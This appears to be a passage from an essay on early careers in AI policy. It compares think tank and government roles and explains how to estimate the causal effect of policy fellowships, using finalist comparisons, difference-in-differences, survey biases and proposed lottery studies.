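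By the time a formal meeting starts, he says, everyone else has worked out their position and any bargaining should be over. A scientist who walks into a room of 25 people and has never seen 20 of them is lost. Researchers can read about this earlier bargaining or hear about it over lunch, but they can't practise it unless they hold a position that someone else needs to bargain over.

Think tank researchers do negotiate from outside government. Moss and his colleague Ben Leo helped design what became the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in poorer countries. When they first took the idea to Senator Bob Corker, he called it terrible. They came back with answers to his objections, and by the third conversation his aide was suggesting improvements. Being outside government also gave them time to develop a large new idea, which officials rarely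 have. P.J. Crowley, who worked at the Center for American Progress and later at the State Department, described a similar advantage in starting with a blank page instead of limits that others have already set.

The Corker story is less encouraging for junior researchers than it sounds, because Moss had already worked at the State Department and knew how officials would react. A research assistant might take notes at such a meeting but would rarely run it.

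Responsibility for the result is even harder to learn from outside. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May, after protests from industry and allied countries, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but the formal repeal came only with a rule in November 2026. For about a year and a half, companies were unsure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, and BIS staff presumably had to answer their questions. While a think tank author whose proposal fails can write an article about why, an official may spend the next year dealing with the consequences. Having to explain a bad definition repeatedly to angry callers teaches an official a lot about drafting.

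Most junior officials also carry little responsibility, and a new analyst doesn't decide whether to repeal a rule. But she sees what happens after publication, which is roughly when a think tank researcher moves on to the next project.

It isn't clear whether starting at a think tank or in government is better on average. The 80,000 Hours guide leaves open how think tanks compare with the policy side of the civil service, and most of the arguments above rest on the experience of a few people, who were often already senior. The answer probably depends on what someone lacks. A chip engineer already has much of the subject knowledge that a think tank would teach her, so she would learn more from a job at BIS. A politics graduate who is new to chip export controls might do better with two years at CSET, where he can learn the subject before he has to answer questions on short deadlines. Emily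 Weinstein took roughly that route from CSET analyst to BIS adviser, though she already had some experience when she joined CSET.

### Getting government practice from outside

Some think tanks offer researchers some experience of government work without a permanent government job. A government secondment, which some of GovAI's Research Scholars have done during their year, gives them the most. A secondee can see which comments come back on a draft, who wrote them and which ones the minister's office ignores. But GovAI doesn't say how many scholars do this or for how long. A scholar who starts a six-month secondment in month five of the year has two months left afterwards to use what they learned or find a job. The host may also keep sensitive work for permanent staff, especially if security clearance takes a long time.

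Client work is a smaller step. RAND's older listing, *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, allowed one day a week for it, which is at most about 26 days over six months and enough for a modest part in one or two projects. It differs from ordinary research mainly because a particular client has asked the question and can say that the answer is no use. Shaan recommends checking in regularly with the project's sponsor and involving decision-makers throughout, partly to find out early what is politically impossible. The researcher still hands over a report at the end and leaves the client to act on it.

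Private advice is closer to an official's daily work. Moss tests ideas with people in government long before he publishes anything. They usually tell him at first that the idea will never work and give two reasons. He tries to address those reasons, then goes back to them. A junior researcher can learn a great deal by recording these objections, because they show concerns that officials have but published reports rarely mention. Moss also writes each private memo to get a particular person to do a particular thing, which is a stricter test than a report has to meet.

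Shaan thinks that researchers overvalue neutral assessments when policymakers often want specific recommendations or even draft legislation. The IAPS brief on cloud computing offers Congress this kind of help. The Senate's bill covered only services that rent out basic computing infrastructure. IAPS proposed wording to add managed platforms on which a customer can train a model, because a Chinese company could otherwise switch to one. It also warned that including ordinary online software, as the House version appeared to do, could give BIS power over access to AI models. Helping with a brief like this is much closer to government drafting than calling for "stronger controls", because a junior researcher has to think through what each definition would allow.

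Public comments are probably the easiest practice to get. Anyone can send BIS comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests the computing threshold and the treatment of linked data centres as topics. A research assistant could spend two weeks working out whether 12 million units is the right limit, who would be just below it and how a company might split its work to stay under it. The comment would have to address the rule's text, and it would go on the public record under the assistant's name or the think tank's. Its influence may be small, because the rule is already in force. BIS told GAO that it had issued its earlier chip rules in this way partly to stop buyers stockpiling chips during the comment period.

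## How much of the outcome the job itself causes

GovAI picks its fellows from about 18,000 applications a year, and many people who can win a place would have done well anyway. An applicant deciding whether to accept a place, or a donor deciding whether to pay for one, needs to know how much the fellowship itself improves a fellow's career.

The job's effect is the difference between what happened to a person who took it and what would have happened to the same person without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so researchers have to estimate it from people who didn't take the job, and it is hard to find people who are similar enough.

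### An example with 100 fellows

Imagine a fellowship with 100 fellows, 60 of whom work in AI governance a year later. Only 5% of the applicants it rejected do. It is tempting to conclude that the fellowship raised people's chances by 55 percentage points. But perhaps 45 of the 100 fellows would have found such work anyway, because they already had a good degree, a published paper or a friend at the AI Security Institute. In that case the fellowship caused 15 of the 60 jobs. The remaining 40 points are a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from whom the programme chose and not from what it did for them:

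observed gap = effect of the fellowship + selection effect

(60 − 5) = (60 − 45) + (45 − 5)

55 = 15 + 40

The 60% placement rate is consistent with a true effect of 50 percentage points or of zero. The effect could even be negative, for instance if several fellows gave up good policy jobs to take part and couldn't get them back.

Comparing fellows with people of similar ages, degrees and work experience may give a misleading estimate of the job's effect. Economists made such comparisons for decades to evaluate job training programmes, and their answers often differed a lot from those of randomised trials. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the problem using American tax records and 37 randomised trials. Because of selection, two well-known older methods were typically off by $4,000 to $4,500 a year in participants' earnings. A machine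 learning model with much longer work histories reduced that error to about $1,700. Once random error is included, the model was about as accurate as the trials.

The model is promising for evaluating job training but doesn't help much with think tanks. It relies on people's earlier earnings, and a 22-year-old fellow may have hardly any. Chetty and colleagues also warn that their method is credible only for programmes similar to the ones they checked it on, so someone would first have to run randomised trials of policy fellowships. Earnings are also a poor measure of success for people who may take a pay cut to join a government. A more practical approach is to compare fellows with applicants who nearly got the same fellowship.

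### Fellows and finalists

Sciepura, Wall and Linos did this for four American public service fellowships in *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Public Administration Review, 2025). The paper covers 2,141 people from 17 cohorts of applicants, with an average of nearly 15 years of data on each. The fellowships were Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the Trump administration has since ended.

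In a policy brief with the same title, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) define the comparison group, the finalists, as people who reached the last stage of selection but didn't get an offer or, in some programmes, a placement. Finalists had wanted a fellowship enough to go through the whole selection process and impressed the selectors for most of it. Data on their careers came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, and covered ten years before the application and up to nine years after it.

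The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. If F is the share of fellows with a government job and N is the share of finalists with one, then:

effect = (F after − F before) − (N after − N before)

The shares below are invented to show how this could produce the result that Sciepura and colleagues found:

| | Before the fellowship | Year after the fellowship | Change |
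|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in government jobs | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
| Finalists in government jobs | 15% | 35% | +20 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 35 points | 30 points |

The gap was 35 points in the year after the fellowship, but fellows already had a five-point lead before it. The cohorts started in different years, so Sciepura and colleagues used a "staggered" version of the method, which allows for this.

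They found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a federal, state or local government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but was still statistically significant eight years after the one- or two-year fellowships began, and so six or seven years after they ended.

The finalists mostly found other work. Linos and colleagues found no evidence that the gap arose because fellows and finalists differed in whether they had a job or were students. Finalists were 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

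However, 57% of finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period. A programme that reported only how many of its alumni had entered government would take credit for many people who could have got there without it. The same caution applies to GovAI's 60% rate, although it measures longer-term AI governance jobs after one year. The 57% and the shrinking gap also suggest that fellowships partly help some people enter government sooner than they otherwise would have. That can still be valuable, because an official who arrives in 2027 instead of 2030 has three more years to work on AI rules while governments are still writing them.

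The method removes any constant difference between the groups, such as fellows always having been a little keener on government. It assumes that without the fellowship, the share working in government would have changed by the same amount in both groups. This is doubtful for the Presidential Management Fellows programme, because finalists had to find a federal job to become fellows. Only about half did in the years before the programme ended, according to FAS's *Government Capacity*. Agencies presumably hired the finalists they liked best, and finalists who accepted a consulting job first would have stopped looking. Some of the 30 points therefore probably still comes from selection, though it is hard to say how much.

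### Why the result doesn't transfer to think tanks

The fellows in the study already worked inside government. In some programmes their agency could hire them directly at the end, so a fellow could have a government job the following year without going through ordinary recruitment. A finalist who wanted the same job had to apply from outside, and federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector. The other obstacles in The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* include long waits to take civil service exams and the need for security clearances. (The People Lab is Linos's research group at Harvard.)

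Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the problem seems to be access to government jobs, not a lack of motivation among young people. If that is right, a think tank should have a much smaller effect, because it can't offer much access. A research assistant at CNAS who wants to work at the Commerce Department usually has to apply the same way a rejected finalist does.

But Linos also thinks that the support of a cohort and the prestige of being selected may help, and a GovAI fellow gets both. If these matter more than access, a good part of the effect could carry over. The study couldn't separate the mechanisms, so we don't know which matters more.

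Job training offers some indirect evidence. Chetty and colleagues found much larger gains in programmes that placed people in internships and jobs in well-paid industries as well as teaching them skills than in programmes that only taught skills. The gains usually lasted. Within five years, 90% of participants in the Year Up United programme had changed jobs, and those who had were still earning about $5,800 a year more than the model predicted they would have earned without the programme. By analogy, a Horizon fellowship, which leads to a full-time placement, should do more for a career than three months of research and seminars. The comparison is loose, though, because a programme that raises wages is very different from one that trains policy researchers.

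The type of work also differs. Child welfare, the focus of Foster America, is largely a government responsibility in the United States, so a fellow who stays in the field will often stay in government. An AI policy researcher has more options outside government, including think tanks, universities and AI companies. A think tank job could make someone less likely to work in government the following year, because the think tank might offer them a second year. That would count as a failure in a study of government employment, even if the researcher had become much better at the work.

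### What Schacht's 17% counts

Another study of fellowships seems much more discouraging. While at Georgetown University's Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, Sarah Schacht collected data on 438 people who had done technology and innovation fellowships between 2011 and 2019. Only 76 of them (17%) were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship, according to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*.

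This doesn't contradict the 30-point result. Schacht measured the share of fellows in government, without a comparison group, while Sciepura and colleagues measured the difference between fellows and finalists. If only 5% of similar technologists would have been in government at that point without a fellowship, the programmes raised the share by 12 points, but if 25% would have been, they lowered it by 8.

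"Two jobs after" is also a demanding test. A fellow who spent four years at a federal agency and then joined a software company would presumably count as having left. It is unclear how to count someone who has had only one job since. Schacht relied partly on LinkedIn and public CVs, and found that a surprising number of former fellows had left no public trace within a year. They may have left public service, or they may work in a part of government where people don't advertise their jobs.

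The rate was 20% for the Presidential Innovation Fellows, 17% for Fuse Corps and 16% for Code for America. With 438 people in total, these differences could easily be due to chance. About a fifth of the fellows became suppliers to the government within two years, and Schacht was concerned enough to recommend a waiting period. Think tanks might see this differently, since many of their alumni are useful to officials without ever joining an agency.

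One reason she gives for fellows leaving is that they start looking for a government job too late. They need to begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends, which for a three-month fellowship means at least three months before it starts.

### What the programmes say about themselves

GovAI reports that around 90% of participants are very likely to recommend its fellowship, and about as many consider it much more valuable for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done. In its last alumni survey, respondents estimated that their time at GovAI had increased the impact they would have in AI governance by around 40%.

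GovAI does well to ask about the alternative, since many programmes ask only whether people enjoyed themselves. But a 40% increase in impact is hard to interpret. If impact meant having a job in the field, it would be the difference between about 43% of alumni having one and the 60% that GovAI reports. That 17-point difference is plausible, and close to the 15 points in the example above. But impact could also mean a more senior job or better research. And if the 40% is an average, it might come from most people answering 40%, or from nine in ten answering zero and the rest answering 400%.

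The results also depend on who responds. Suppose half of 100 alumni answer a survey and 45 of those 50 are very positive. The programme can truthfully report 90%, but if only half of the people who didn't answer feel the same way, the real figure is 70%. Someone who left the field or didn't get on with their supervisor has less reason to fill in the form. GovAI gives no response rate for either survey. In 2025 it also reported that 90% of respondents would strongly recommend its part-time Policy Program, which 16 people had completed. Fourteen out of 16 would be 88% and 15 would be 94%, so either GovAI rounded the figure or some people didn't reply.

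Alumni may also want to stay on good terms with the people asking them about the programme. GovAI's research managers help evaluate the programme and may later recommend alumni for jobs. At Horizon, the staff who support fellows and match them with hosts may also run the surveys. An anonymous survey run by someone else would reduce this problem.

Like GovAI and Horizon, Britain's Economic and Social Research Council relied on its own participants when it evaluated its policy fellowships. Its early evaluation (ESRC, 2024) called the scheme very successful. Evaluators interviewed 18 of the first 24 fellows, and all 18 said they had enjoyed the fellowship and gained a good understanding of how research and policy connect. That is three-quarters of the group, whatever the other six thought. But people can enjoy a fellowship and learn from it without it changing their careers.

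Even if everyone answered honestly, alumni might not know how much a programme had helped them. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox) compared participants' ratings of an American job training programme with estimates of its effects from a randomised experiment, and found that the two were unrelated. Ratings were higher for people who had received more services, who were doing well afterwards, or whose situation had improved since they joined. Participants seem to have judged the programme by how things turned out for them. A GovAI alumnus with a good job at the AI Security Institute could easily do the same.

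In *Can Business Owners form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) surveyed entrants to a Nigerian business competition with prizes averaging $50,000, many of which went to entrants chosen at random. He asked winners how likely they would be to be running a business if they had lost, and how many employees and how much in monthly sales they would have. He asked losers the same questions about what would have happened if they had won. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them, and losers dramatically overestimated how much it would have helped their firms grow. Their answers also couldn't be used to tell which groups of entrants had benefited most.

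The 40% is more likely to be too high than too low, although a cash prize is quite unlike a fellowship and GovAI's alumni may be more careful with probabilities than most people. Alumni are better placed to report facts than to estimate probabilities. GovAI could ask new fellows, on the day they accept, what other offers they have and what they would do without the fellowship. It could then distinguish someone who turned down a job at RAND from someone whose only other plan was to keep applying.

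Horizon relies mainly on career outcomes, but what it counts has changed:

- When recruiting its 2026 cohort, Horizon said that 100% of its alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and public service or to graduate programmes.
- In January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said that "a large majority" of alumni stayed in policy and public service careers.
- By July 2026, the figure was over 90% moving to full-time policy and government roles, in the announcement reprinted by Binghamton University.

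The rate may have fallen from 100% to 90% only because Horizon no longer counts graduate students as successes, which would make the newer figure more informative. The rate is high either way, but Horizon chose these people from a large pool because they seemed likely to succeed in policy, and it doesn't publish what happened to those it narrowly rejected. The fellowship would look very effective if 30% of that group also work in policy, but only modestly helpful if 80% do.

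Its placement rate of nearly 100% is even less informative about careers, because hosts don't have to pay the salary. A better measure would be how many participants are in jobs paid for by an employer after the funding ends.

### A study of one programme's finalists

The best way to find out what an AI policy fellowship adds would be to track its fellows and rejected finalists for several years. GovAI is a good candidate because it expected to have around 100 fellows in 2026 and already has a database of its alumni's careers. It would need to collect the same information about the rejected finalists.

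Ideally, GovAI would also choose some of its fellows by lottery, as the Nigerian competition did with some of its winners. That competition had almost 24,000 applications, not many more than GovAI gets. The highest-scoring entrants won automatically, and the organisers then drew another 729 winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists (McKenzie 2015). GovAI could similarly admit its 50 strongest candidates each year and draw the other 50 from about 150 finalists whom interviewers consider roughly equal. On average, the 50 lottery winners and 100 losers would differ only in whether they got a place.

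Interviewers probably can't reliably tell the 60th-best candidate from the 160th, so choosing among them by lottery should barely lower the quality of those selected. GovAI may still dislike the idea, since it works hard to choose the best people. Candidates might object more strongly, although a lottery is arguably no less fair than depending on which grader read their application.

A study needs more people to detect a smaller effect. The figures in the table are for a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that 60% of winners end up in AI governance and that researchers lose touch with 15% of participants.

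| True effect | Losers working in AI governance | Winners to recruit | Losers to recruit | Years of recruitment at 50 winners a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 30% | About 35 | About 70 | 1 |
| 15 points | 45% | About 150 | About 300 | 3 |
| 10 points | 50% | About 340 | About 680 | 7 |

Three years of recruitment seems a reasonable compromise. A cheaper version without a lottery could start now. GovAI had about 117 fellows in 2024 and 2025. If it could trace all of them and the same number of rejected finalists, it could probably detect a difference of 18 points between the groups. But the interviewers had reasons for rejecting those finalists, so part of any difference would be a selection effect.

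The main outcome should be a full-time job in AI governance one year and three years after the lottery. Researchers should define what counts as such a job before the first draw, and record government jobs, think tank jobs, company jobs and graduate school separately. The people who classify the jobs should see CVs with the fellowship removed, so they aren't more likely to count a borderline job because the applicant was a fellow.

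The study should also measure skill. Finalists have already done a paid work test, so GovAI could pay both fellows and rejected finalists to do a similar test six months after the fellowship, and have outsiders mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. At $100 each, testing 450 people would cost $45,000, less than half the lowest salary GovAI typically pays a research manager in Washington. If fellows get better jobs but don't write better memos than the rejected finalists, the fellowship is probably helping through contacts and reputation, and GovAI might want to spend less on seminars and more on introductions.

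Losers have less reason to stay in touch, which could distort the results, so researchers should pay them for their time and check public profiles for everyone. Many losers will also do another fellowship or get into GovAI on a second attempt. Researchers should still count them as losers, because moving the most persistent people out of that group would bring back the selection effect. The study would then measure how much better an offer from GovAI is than the next-best option. This comparison is what an applicant needs, but a donor who funds several similar programmes would underestimate their combined effect by relying on it.

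Competition for jobs could push the result in the other direction. Suppose a winner and a loser both apply for the same post at the AI Security Institute, and the winner gets it because of the fellowship. The study records one more job among winners and one fewer among losers, although the institute would have hired one person either way. In a field with few openings, a fellowship could look very effective for its fellows while adding few people to the field.

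The result would also apply only to borderline candidates during those three years. The strongest applicants might gain less because they already have good options, or more because they can make better use of a supervisor. A programme's effect can also change over time. Chetty and colleagues estimated that Year Up United raised annual earnings by about $5,200 for people who enrolled in 2007, by $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, and by about $9,100 for those who enrolled in 2022. GovAI's fellowship has grown quickly, so its effect may have changed just as much.

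Staff posts would be much harder to study. A think tank hiring a research assistant wants its first choice and won't usually choose between two finalists at random. Researchers could compare the people hired with the runners-up, but even ten think tanks that each hired four assistants a year would take almost four years to hire 150. They would also all have to agree to stay in touch with people they had turned down.
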